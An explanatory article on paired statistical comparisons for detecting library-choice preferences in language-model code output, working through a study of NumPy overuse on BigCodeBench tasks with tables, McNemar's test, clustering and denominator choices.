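# Paired comparisons for detecting preference biases in language-model outputs, and the limits of a single reference answer

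## Preferences, defaults and the statistics of paired comparisons

A language model often has several acceptable ways to do what a user asks, and it tends to return to the same few. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the mean of a list of numbers, and the model writes a correct one that imports NumPy, a library for numerical work on large arrays. The import is unnecessary, since plain Python can sum the list and divide by its length in one line, but the function would still pass a test of correctness. A single answer can't show whether the model imported NumPy because of something in the request or because it tends to use NumPy regardless.

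The wording of a prompt affects what a model's output can show about its preferences. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) compares models' use of NumPy with the solutions supplied with each task. An example prompt in the paper asks for the means of several lists of random integers and requires the model to import at least one external library. Because this requirement rules out plain Python, the model's choice of library can be evidence of a habit, but the import itself cannot.

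### Options, defaults and baselines

An *option* is one of several acceptable ways to do a task, such as a library, a programming language or a tool. A *default* is the option a model picks when nothing in the task or its surroundings favours one. A *task-driven choice* changes when the needs of the task change. To tell a default from a task-driven choice, a researcher has to vary the need. If a model imports NumPy both to multiply two large matrices and to average ten numbers, the first import is little evidence of a default, because nearly any programmer would do the same, but the second looks more like one.

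Language models produce text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give NumPy on one run and plain Python on the next. A *sample* is one independent response to a prompt, and an option's *selection rate* is the share of samples in which it appears. The *temperature* setting controls how concentrated the draws are. At temperature 1 the model uses its probabilities unchanged, lower values favor the most likely piece more strongly, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely piece. If a choice between two libraries came down to a single draw with probabilities of 60% and 40%, halving the temperature would change them to 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 0 would change them to 100% and 0%.

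To call a model's selection rate biased, a researcher must say what rate an unbiased chooser would have had, which is the *baseline*. A model that uses NumPy on all of a hundred matrix problems has a selection rate of 100% but may have no bias. A *preference* is a tendency to pick an option more often than the baseline, a term used here without any claim about what the model wants. Suppose a model picks one of five libraries in 60% of samples. If the baseline is an equal split, with 20% for each library, the model overuses that library by 40 percentage points. If the baseline is instead how often experienced programmers choose the library for the same tasks, the same 60% shows no preference when they choose it 60% of the time, and underuse when they choose it 80% of the time.

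Many baselines come from a *benchmark*, a fixed collection of tasks with a way of scoring the responses. Each task often has a *reference answer* (also called ground truth or a gold answer), which the benchmark treats as correct. A single reference answer is a noisy baseline for preferences because it records only one of the acceptable solutions.

Some apparent preferences are due to *position bias*, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the prompt. A model that always takes the first of two listed tools will select tool A 100% of the time if the researcher always lists A first. If the researcher runs each task in both orders, the rate falls to 50%, which is correct for a model with no preference between the tools. The effect can be large in practice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in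 which minor reorderings of the answer choices moved models by up to eight places in the rankings on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

### Differences on the same task

Some tasks suit a given option much better than others. If a researcher measured NumPy use on one set of tasks under one condition and on another set under a second condition, part of any gap would come from differences between the two sets. A *paired comparison* removes that part by using the same tasks under both conditions. It can compare two models, two wordings of a request, two orders of the options, or a model and a reference answer.

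For task i, let Aᵢ be the selection rate of the option under the first condition and Bᵢ its selection rate under the second. The paired difference is

Dᵢ = Aᵢ − Bᵢ

and the estimate of the effect is the average of Dᵢ over all n tasks. Say a model uses NumPy in five of five samples on one task and in one of five on another. Under a second wording the counts fall to four and zero. The two tasks sit 80 points apart in selection rate, yet the difference is 20 points on both, and the differences are all that enters the estimate.

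How much this helps depends on how closely the two conditions move together across tasks. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the last term, the covariance, is large when tasks that bring out the option under one condition also bring it out under the other. An unpaired comparison has no such term to subtract. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance in half.

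Real evaluations show gains of about this size. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons between open models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the unpaired formula prescribed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examines HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a typical pair of models near 50% accuracy, an unpaired test needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach significance at the 5% level. A paired test needs about 8, and a paired test that also averages over many samples per problem needs only 2 to 4. All of Wang's data concern right and wrong answers, and choices of library may not be correlated to the same degree. That correlation is easy to measure, though, and the formula holds for any value of it.

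Pairing with an equal-split baseline does not change the variance, because the baseline is the same number on every task and subtracting it shifts every Dᵢ by a constant. A reference answer does vary from task to task, and it has no sampling noise of its own because it never changes between runs.

### More tasks or more samples

Two kinds of variation make the average difference uncertain. The true difference varies from task to task (between-task variance), and the samples on any one task scatter around that task's own true difference (within-task variance). With k samples per task under each condition, the standard error of the average, which is the typical size of its error, is

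standard error = √[ (between-task variance + within-task variance / k) / n ]

Here the within-task variance is for a single pair of samples, one from each condition. If one side is a fixed reference answer, only the model's samples contribute to it. n divides both terms, but k divides only the second.

Take a between-task variance of 0.04 and a within-task variance of 0.20:

| Tasks (n) | Samples per task (k) | n × k | Standard error |
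|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.013 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.092 |

Going from one sample to five on the 500 tasks removes over 40% of the error. Going from five to a hundred takes twenty times as many samples and removes less than a third of the remaining error. More samples can't reduce the error below 0.0089, which is due to between-task variance alone. The first and last rows use the same number of responses, but the design with five tasks has four times the error. With only five tasks, the 95% confidence interval also needs a multiplier of about 2.8 instead of the usual 1.96, so it extends about 25 percentage points either side of the estimate. Twist and colleagues used a design of this kind for part of their study, with five project descriptions and 100 responses for each.

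Taking more samples per task cannot replace adding more tasks. For a fixed budget of n × k samples, the formula gives the smallest error at k = 1 if new tasks are available. Extra samples per task are useful when no new tasks are available, or when a researcher wants to know how consistent the choice is on each task, which a single sample cannot show.

If the researcher wants to make a claim about only these five prompts, however, the between-task term drops out and the standard error in the last row becomes 0.02. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, separates performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. An error of 0.02 is respectable for a claim about the five prompts, but it doesn't apply to claims about any others.

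Whether more of the noise comes from differences between questions or from sampling depends on whether a study measures accuracy levels or paired differences. Messing measured accuracy levels on MMLU, where scores vary with question difficulty, and found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy. Asking each question three times, at the expense of asking more questions, gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design that allocated the calls well. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need a theory of capability, likewise ranks the number of questions first and advises against repeated sampling as a way to cut variance. Wang measured paired differences, which remove shared difficulty, and found that sampling noise usually exceeds question noise, so averaging over samples adds a lot of power. A preference study that uses pairing should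 expect to be closer to Wang's case, so taking a few samples per task is sensible once the supply of tasks is exhausted.

Tasks need not all get the same number of samples. A model that picks NumPy with probability p on a task has a within-task variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even chance and close to zero when the model nearly always makes the same choice. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, exploit this by deciding after each response which prompt to sample next. They estimated how many prompts produce a behaviour with more than a set probability, and on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks they needed 43 to 44% fewer responses than uniform sampling. On a set of harmful requests, nearly all of which the model treated alike, the method saved almost no responses. It would probably also save little on tasks where a model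 has a strong default.

A researcher chooses n before the study, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula most people now start from. To detect a true difference δ four times out of five, at the 5% level, the number of tasks must be about

n = 7.85 × (between-task variance + within-task variance / k) / δ²

With the variances above, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points requires 754 tasks at one sample each, or 252 tasks at five samples each. Miller's paper brought together techniques that other sciences had used for decades, at a time when developers still reported most benchmark scores without error bars. That habit has been slow to change, and *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for these calculations, still has to point out that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

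#### What the formula leaves out

The standard error does not capture uncertainty from anything that every task in a study shares. If a researcher puts 500 tasks into one prompt template, adding tasks narrows the interval around a value that may hold only for that template. In Messing's simulations, when prompt wording and similar choices add variance that the researcher has not measured, 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows. The remedy is to write several templates and sample wording as well as tasks. Wording mattered little on MMLU, where accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.3% across four variants, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to how easily a stray phrase can change a choice of library.

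Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to eliminate within-task variance. In one of his examples, a model's chance of a right answer varies evenly between one third and certainty across questions. Setting the temperature to 0 rounds each chance up to 1 or down to 0, which raises average accuracy from 67% to 75% and makes the variance between questions five times larger. In Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, question noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and sampling noise at 0.8, but the total hardly changed. Setting the temperature to 0 is a more serious problem for preferences, because the study is measuring the selection rate itself. In the single-draw case, a model that chooses NumPy 60% of the time on every task would always choose it at a temperature of 0. The right temperature is therefore the one at which people use the model.

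### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is the natural choice when each task gives a yes or no under each condition. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains it with a toy table of 20 cases, comparing two methods by whether each gets the answer right. The same counts can be used to study preferences, for example by having a model do 20 tasks once under each of two wordings and recording whether it used NumPy each time.

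| | NumPy under wording B | No NumPy under wording B |
|---|---|---|
| **NumPy under wording A** | 7 | 8 |
| **No NumPy under wording A** | 1 | 4 |

The selection rate is 15 of 20 under wording A and 8 of 20 under wording B, a difference of 35 points. On 11 tasks the outcome was the same under both wordings, so those tasks don't help show which wording produces more NumPy. The test therefore uses only the nine tasks where the outcomes differ, called discordant pairs. If the wording had no effect on the selection rate, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either wording. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed 8 to 1, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 9) / 512, or 0.039. This is just under the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

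An older version of the test replaces the coin-toss calculation with an approximation. It squares the difference between the two discordant counts, divides by their sum, and compares the result, here 49/9 = 5.44, with a chi-squared distribution. This gives a p-value of 0.020, half the exact figure. With fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, the exact version is the usual choice, although it is conservative. Even in large samples, the two versions can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. Kotawala reports a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, for which the approximation gave 0.049 and the exact test 0.054. These p-values are too close to justify treating one as a discovery and the other as a failure.

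A study also needs at least six discordant pairs to reach the 5% level, however many tasks it has, because five pairs that all point the same way give an exact p-value of 0.0625. A model with a strong default produces almost no discordant pairs, because it picks the same option under every condition. A non-significant result then means that the manipulation changed few choices, and the model may still have a preference.

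### Keeping the samples of a task together

McNemar's test takes one pair of outcomes per task, so entering all 100 pairs from five samples per task overstates the evidence. If the model in the toy example gave the same response all five times, the discordant counts would become 40 and 5, and the p-value would fall from 0.039 to less than one in ten million, although the four extra rounds of sampling added no information. Real models are less repetitive, but the error is in the same direction. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this error pseudoreplication, the treatment of repeated responses as though they came from independent participants.

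Its size is easy to work out. Samples of one task form a *cluster*, a group of observations that tend to resemble each other. If m is the number of observations per cluster and r the correlation between two observations in the same cluster, the true variance of the average exceeds the naive one by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

In the example above, r is the between-task share of the total variance, 0.04 / 0.24, or one sixth. For five tasks with 100 samples each, the factor is 17.5. Treating the 500 samples as independent would give a standard error of 0.022 instead of the correct 0.092.

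The simplest fix is to average each task's samples first, as Dᵢ already does, and then work with the n differences. Another is to use a *clustered standard error*, which adds up the products of deviations within each cluster and so grows when results in a cluster resemble each other. Miller computed clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic's models. The clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which puts the same arithmetic problems in many languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

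The third remedy is the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. From n tasks, the researcher draws n at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all of each drawn task's samples under both conditions. The researcher computes the average difference, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of generated code for data analysis, does this with 304 queries and 4,000 repetitions, and warns that drawing single rows would understate the uncertainty because each query appears under many conditions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, because each has several paraphrases that are not independent. Miller considers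 the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages over many questions, where the formulas are enough. The bootstrap also can't make up for having too few tasks, since five tasks allow only 126 different resamples, all drawn from the same five.

Clusters can be larger than a task. Programming tasks from one codebase share its conventions and installed libraries, so a model's choices on them are likely to be correlated. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of leaderboards for coding agents, notes that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, draws on only 12 repositories. The paper treats its results from resampling by repository as a stress test, because 12 clusters are too few to guarantee that the method is accurate. Even a weak correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, into their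 14 subjects. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but it raised the number of questions needed to confirm the gap between them from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

Comparing a model with itself is a direct check on any of these procedures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test: two sets of samples from the same model go through the whole analysis, and since there is no true difference, the analysis should find one no more often than its stated error rate. Reruns also show how much individual verdicts can change while the total stays nearly the same. In a retest reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the model Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems on the first run and 8 on the second, but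 gave the same verdict on only 11. A researcher who had compared two different prompts on those problems, with one sample each, might have attributed the seven changes to the prompts.

### Many tests at once

A study of eight models and ten libraries has 80 chances to find a preference. If none exists, a 5% test will still flag about four of them. The comparisons in such a study are seldom independent, which changes the chance of at least one false positive but doesn't remove the problem. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and ran all six pairwise tests. At least one test was significant in 19% of the simulations, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests.

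The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the simulation, it reduced the false-alarm rate to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and can reject more null hypotheses. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, compares the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and continues until a p-value exceeds its threshold. If three tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.039, only the first falls below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0167, but all three fall below Holm's thresholds of 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. A researcher screening hundreds of libraries may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which allows some false alarms but controls their expected share of the findings.

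Correcting for multiple comparisons changed some conclusions when Mandujano Reyes compared six real models of similar strength on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction and three after it. The toy result for the two wordings, with a p-value of 0.039, would also lose significance after correction if it were the smallest p-value from just two tests.

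Deciding which tests belong to one family is partly a matter of judgement, so it is safest to decide before seeing any data. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports Holm's correction twice, once over all 40 of its tests and once over the 28 fixed in a written plan before the main runs. Studies of preference especially need this discipline, because the most overused option is usually the one a researcher notices. A researcher who scans the imports for 30 libraries, sees that one stands out and tests only that one has in effect run 30 tests.

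## NumPy in generated code, set against reference solutions

If a programmer has solved a task without NumPy, a model that imports NumPy for the same task did not need to. Twist and colleagues made this comparison on 525 programming tasks, using one reference solution per task. They published the study in July 2026. The first version, posted in 2025, was titled *LLMs Love Python* (Twist, Syme and colleagues, 2025), which refers to a second experiment on the choice of programming language.

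The researchers conclude that models overuse popular libraries, especially NumPy. They found NumPy in many generated programs whose reference solutions don't use it. But how large the overuse appears depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark contains and which total is used as the denominator.

### How the experiment worked

The tasks come from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 Python problems in seven domains, including computation, visualisation and cryptography. Each problem describes a function to write, lists the libraries to import, and comes with a reference solution and unit tests that check whether the function works. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, counts 139 libraries across the tasks and an average of 2.8 per task. Some are part of Python's standard library, while the others, including NumPy, are external, so users have to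 install them separately.

To remove hints about which library to use, Twist and colleagues cut the list of imports and the description of the function's output from the end of each task. They kept the 813 tasks whose reference solution uses at least one external library, then dropped every task whose text still named one, which left 525. Each prompt consisted of the task description, a request for self-contained Python code and a final instruction to "choose, import and use at least one external library".

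The study tested eight models: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and four models with downloadable weights (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-LLM and Mistral-7B). All date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates below may not hold for the models programmers use at the end of 2026.

Each model answered every task three times, in fresh sessions. A script searched the responses for import statements and counted a model as using NumPy on a task if any of the three responses imported it. This rule raises the count for a library that a model uses only some of the time. An import also doesn't prove that the program uses the library.

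Each model ran at its default settings, so part of the difference between two models could come from temperature. The open models have lower default temperatures, and Twist and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them look less varied. A model that repeats itself has fewer chances to import NumPy in at least one of three responses.

### What the models imported

All eight models used NumPy, pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts) more than any other libraries. In the 2025 version, each of the three led the fourth most-used library by at least 22 percentage points, and no model used more than 39 different libraries over the whole set.

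Twist and colleagues also looked for good alternatives that the models rarely or never used. Polars, a newer library that does much the same work as pandas, was gaining GitHub stars about twice as fast. Pandas appeared in solutions to 58% of the problems and Polars in none. Plotly, an alternative to Matplotlib, appeared in solutions to 0.4%. Stars measure popularity more than quality, but comparing similar libraries is useful because a task that suits pandas would often suit Polars too.

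The study's best-known figure concerns only NumPy. A July 2025 version described the use of NumPy as "unnecessary" in up to 48% of cases, while the published abstract describes it as "not required" in up to 45%. A case is a task on which the model imported NumPy, and "up to" refers to the highest rate among the eight models.

The newer wording is easier to defend. A working solution without NumPy shows that the task doesn't require it, but not that the import added nothing, since NumPy might have made the function shorter or faster. The change in the number seems to come from a difference in counting. The first version had 526 tasks, 301 of them with references that leave NumPy out, while the published version has 525 tasks and 305 such references.

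### What the tasks call for

BigCodeBench contains a lot of data analysis. According to *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), 63% of its tasks use a computation library and 31% a visualisation library. Of the 525 reference solutions that Twist and colleagues kept, 232 import pandas, 220 import NumPy and 216 import Matplotlib. A program that copied every reference would therefore import NumPy on 42% of those tasks.

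A model that copied the references would also reproduce much of the pattern that looks like a preference. The three most common libraries in the references are the three the models use most. The fourth, the machine-learning library scikit-learn, appears in 98 references, 22 percentage points behind Matplotlib. Twist and colleagues reported a minimum gap of the same size for the models. The ranking of libraries on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a default, because a model with no defaults should produce a similar ranking.

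The filtering by Twist and colleagues probably made the concentration worse. *PATH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through long series of tasks, includes 120 tasks from BigCodeBench. These tasks use 55 libraries, with pandas in 39 tasks, Matplotlib in 38 and NumPy in 35. NumPy is therefore in 29% of them, compared with 42% of the tasks left after the filtering.

The first filter alone could produce this difference. It removed 327 tasks (29% of the benchmark) whose references use only the standard library and so can't contain NumPy. If NumPy is in 29% of all the references, it is in about 41% of those that remain. This assumes that the 120 tasks resemble the benchmark as a whole, which they may not.

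The second filter, which removed tasks that name a library, has a less predictable effect. It prevents a model from choosing a library just because the task names it, but a task can hint at a library in other ways. A filter for names wouldn't catch a request for a "DataFrame", the type of table that most Python programmers associate with pandas. Polars has DataFrames too, but the word makes pandas the obvious choice.

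### A two-by-two table for NumPy

To separate what the tasks call for from what the model adds, a researcher can sort the tasks by whether the reference uses NumPy and then by whether the model does. An appendix to the study gives the counts for every model. For GPT-4o-mini they are:

| | Reference uses NumPy | Reference does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model uses NumPy** | 181 | 133 | 314 |
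| **Model does not** | 39 | 172 | 211 |
| **Total** | 220 | 305 | 525 |

GPT-4o-mini used NumPy on 82% of the tasks whose reference solution uses it and on 44% of the others. This 38-point gap shows that the model's choice depends a good deal on the task, since a model that imported NumPy purely out of habit would use it at the same rate in both groups. The 44% might reflect a default. It is the rate of *off-reference use*, meaning use of an option on a task whose reference answer does not use it.

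A task may be among the 133 because the model replaced the reference's library with NumPy, or because it used the same library as the reference and also imported NumPy. Every reference in the set has at least one external library, so in the second case the model had already satisfied the instruction without NumPy. The published counts don't distinguish the two cases.

McNemar's test on this table compares the 133 tasks where only the model uses NumPy with the 39 where only the reference does, and the difference is significant far beyond the 5% level. Overall, the model uses NumPy in 94 more tasks than the references do, a difference of 18 percentage points.

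Unlike the other models, DeepSeek-LLM used NumPy on fewer tasks than the references did, 206 against 220. It used NumPy on 76 tasks where the reference doesn't and left it out on 90 where the reference has it. The corresponding counts are 83 and 65 for Qwen-2.5-Coder and 94 and 71 for Mistral-7B. None of these three differences is significant at the 5% level, even though the any-of-three rule favours a finding of overuse. For the other five models, the excess is between 16 and 29 points.

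DeepSeek-LLM's choices differed from the references' on 166 of the 525 tasks, but the net difference was near zero because the differences in one direction roughly cancelled those in the other.

### Choosing what to divide by

The 45% in the abstract and the 44% for GPT-4o-mini have different denominators. Both are percentages of off-reference tasks, but the 45% is out of all the tasks on which the model used NumPy, and the 44% is out of the 305 tasks on which off-reference use was possible. The next table gives both percentages for each model.

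| Model | Uses NumPy, reference does too (of 220) | Off-reference use (of 305) | As a share of the 305 | As a share of the model's NumPy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 206 | 165 | 54% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 188 | 152 | 50% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 182 | 143 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 181 | 133 | 44% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 181 | 122 | 40% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 149 | 94 | 31% | 39% |
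| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 155 | 83 | 27% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-LLM | 130 | 76 | 25% | 37% |

The choice of denominator changes how similar the models appear. Their rates all fall between 35% and 45% as a share of their own NumPy use, but as a share of the 305 tasks, the highest rate is more than twice the lowest. Models that import NumPy often tend to do so on both kinds of task, so the numerator and denominator of the first measure rise together and the difference between models largely disappears.

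The choice of denominator can also change the models' order. Among tasks where the model used NumPy, 83 of 238 (35%) were off-reference for Qwen-2.5-Coder and 76 of 206 (37%) for DeepSeek-LLM, which makes DeepSeek-LLM look slightly worse. As shares of all 305 tasks, the rates are 27% for Qwen-2.5-Coder and 25% for DeepSeek-LLM.

The reversal comes from the tasks whose reference does use NumPy. Qwen-2.5-Coder used NumPy on 155 of them and DeepSeek-LLM on only 130. If Qwen-2.5-Coder had also used it on 130, without changing its behavior on the other 305 tasks, its share would have risen from 35% to 39%. A measure of overuse shouldn't get worse because a model used a library less often where the reference uses it. On the 305 tasks, the gap between the two models is only about 2 points, with an unpaired standard error of 3.6, so these data don't establish which model has the stronger tendency.

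Dividing by the model's own NumPy use gives the chance that a NumPy import in its output, on this mix of tasks, has no counterpart in the reference. This helps a reviewer of generated code estimate how many imports to query. For measuring how readily a model uses NumPy where the reference doesn't, the 305 tasks are the right denominator.

### NumPy compared with other libraries

GPT-4o-mini's counts for the other common libraries give a sense of whether 44% is high:

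| Library | References with it | Model uses it too | Off-reference tasks | Share of possible tasks | Share of the model's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 220 | 181 | 133 | 44% | 42% |
| pandas | 232 | 197 | 57 | 19% | 22% |
| Matplotlib | 216 | 217 | 56 | 18% | 21% |
| seaborn (statistical charts) | 43 | 25 | 10 | 2% | 29% |
| SciPy (scientific computing) | 62 | 40 | 8 | 2% | 17% |
| NLTK (text processing) | 18 | 10 | 7 | 1% | 41% |
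| scikit-learn | 98 | 84 | 4 | 1% | 5% |
| Requests (web requests) | 25 | 27 | 3 | 1% | 10% |

The NLTK result is another reason not to divide by the model's own use. Its 41% is almost the same as NumPy's 42%, but it comes from only seven of a possible 507 tasks, too few to suggest that GPT-4o-mini imports NLTK everywhere. The percentage is high because the reference solutions rarely use NLTK, so a few extra uses make up a large share of the model's total.

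Scikit-learn contrasts most clearly with NumPy. GPT-4o-mini used scikit-learn on 86% of the tasks whose reference solution uses it, slightly above the equivalent rate for NumPy, but on only 4 of the other 427 tasks. No model used it on more than seven tasks whose reference doesn't. The overuse of NumPy is evidently not just part of a general tendency to add well-known data-science libraries.

This is only moderate evidence of a default, because the two libraries do different jobs. Programmers use scikit-learn for specific purposes, such as fitting a statistical model, and it is rarely useful in other tasks. NumPy can generate random numbers, take averages and handle lists of values, so it is an acceptable choice on many tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. A library with more acceptable uses will appear more often where the reference doesn't use it, even if the model has no preference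 for it.

Pandas and Matplotlib are fairer comparisons because both are general tools and each appears in about as many reference solutions as NumPy. GPT-4o-mini's off-reference rate for NumPy is more than twice its rate for either library. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the most off-reference NumPy use, at a rate of 54%, compared with about 20% each for Pandas and Matplotlib.

Some of the published counts can't be right. Requests appears in 25 reference solutions, but six models are listed as matching the reference's use of it on 27 tasks, and the other two on 26. GPT-4o-mini is listed with 217 matches for Matplotlib, which appears in only 216 references. Perhaps the script that counted the references used a slightly different rule or list of tasks from the script that counted the matches.

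According to the paper's text, NumPy appears in solutions to 192 of the 305 tasks whose references lack it, yet no single model used it on more than 165. The 192 could be the number of tasks on which at least one model used NumPy, or it may be left over from the paper's first version, which reported 192 of 301. An error of one or two tasks would change the NumPy rates by less than a percentage point. That wouldn't change the main pattern, but it would matter for comparisons as close as the one between Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM.

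### What the instruction to use a library changes

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) lists the decisions an engineer makes about outside code, including whether to use an external library at all, which one to use, and whether a library already in the project would do. The instruction in the main experiment settles the first decision in advance.

To find out whether the instruction inflated the results, Twist and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or weakens one part of a set-up to see how much it contributes. They gave GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder four versions of the prompt:

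- the original, which requires an external library
- one that allows an external library if the model wants it
- one that says nothing about libraries
- one that limits the model to the standard library "unless strictly necessary"

Use of the most common libraries didn't fall substantially under the second and third versions, and sometimes rose. Under the fourth, both models imported external libraries less often and used fewer different ones, but still chose from the same small group. Twist and colleagues conclude that the wording mainly affects how often a model uses external libraries and has little influence on which ones.

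For these two models, then, the instruction is not the main cause of the heavy use. The ablation is weaker evidence that the use is a habit, because all four prompts were tested on BigCodeBench tasks that had passed the same filters. Every reference solution uses an external library, so a model that chose libraries to suit the task would often import one without any instruction. The results also pool tasks whose reference uses NumPy with those whose reference does not, so they can't show whether a neutral prompt would have produced fewer than 133 off-reference tasks.

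The fourth prompt used the same tasks as before, so wherever a model stopped importing a library, the earlier import was optional, though perhaps still sensible.

A more direct test would use the 327 tasks that the first filter removed. Their reference solutions use only the standard library, so any NumPy import would differ from the reference. With a prompt that doesn't mention libraries, the model would also be free to import nothing. If GPT-4o-mini still used NumPy on a large share of these tasks, that would be much stronger evidence that it uses NumPy by default than the 525 tasks can provide.

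The 2025 version of the study contains some evidence from outside the benchmark. The researchers asked each model 100 times for the initial code of a distributed computing project, which spreads work over several machines. Mistral-7B used Dask, a library made for this purpose, and imported NumPy every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku imported NumPy in 71% of its responses and GPT-4o-mini in 28%. Dask alone was enough to satisfy the instruction, so the instruction doesn't explain the NumPy imports. But this evidence comes from a single project description, and example code for Dask often imports NumPy too because Dask's arrays closely follow NumPy's.

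### Rebalancing a skewed benchmark

The simplest remedy for a skewed set of tasks is to *stratify* it by dividing the tasks into groups and reporting a rate for each. The two-by-two table already does this with two groups. It also lets readers work out the same model's overall rate on a different mix of tasks.

Let π be the share of tasks whose reference uses NumPy, h the model's rate of NumPy use on those tasks, and f its rate on the others. The model's overall selection rate is

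πh + (1 − π)f

and the share of its NumPy use that is off-reference is

(1 − π)f / [πh + (1 − π)f]

For GPT-4o-mini, h is 0.82 and f is 0.44. If both stay the same while the mix changes, the results are:

| References with NumPy (π) | Tasks on which the model uses NumPy | Excess over the references | Off-reference share of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | +37 points | 83% |
| 42% (the actual set) | 60% | +18 points | 42% |
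| 80% | 75% | −5 points | 12% |

A study could thus report the same behaviour as 83% or 12%, and as heavy overuse or mild underuse. DeepSeek-LLM's apparent restraint also depends partly on how many of the references use NumPy. On a set where a tenth of them do, it would use NumPy on 28% of the tasks, 18 percentage points more than the references. A study should therefore always report h and f, whatever summary its abstract gives.

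Reweighting has a cost in precision. With weights W for the groups, rates p and group sizes n, the standard error of the overall rate is

standard error = √[ Σ W² p(1 − p) / n ]

For GPT-4o-mini, this is 2.0 points on the actual mix of tasks. It rises to 2.6 points when the NumPy group counts for only 10%, because nearly all the weight then falls on 305 of the 525 tasks.

Grouping tasks only by whether the reference uses NumPy is unlikely to be enough. The 305 tasks whose reference doesn't use it include some that use pandas, where a programmer might well use NumPy too, and others that only fetch a web page. If most of the 133 tasks where the model used NumPy and the reference didn't are pandas tasks, the model's behaviour is much easier to justify. Separate rates for the two kinds of task would show whether they are, and could be calculated from the results for each task without new model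 responses.

Grouping tasks by library is awkward, though, because a single reference often uses several. The counts for pandas, NumPy and Matplotlib add up to 668 on 525 tasks, so many tasks would belong to more than one group. The groups have to be combinations, such as pandas without NumPy, pandas with NumPy, and neither. It would be better to group tasks by what they need. Before looking at any model's output, people who know Python could label each task by whether it involves large arrays, matrix operations or only a few numbers. A model that uses NumPy by default would often use it even on tasks that involve only a few numbers.

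Another approach is to balance the tasks when building the benchmark. *DSCodeBench* (2025) has 1,000 data-science problems spread over ten libraries, from 54 for LightGBM, a machine-learning library, to 131 for NumPy. Pandas has 92, SciPy 112 and scikit-learn 108. No library dominates by number of problems, and each has enough for a usable estimate. A baseline is still needed because a problem filed under pandas may also call for NumPy. Even with equal numbers of problems per library, an unbiased model would not necessarily use each library equally often.

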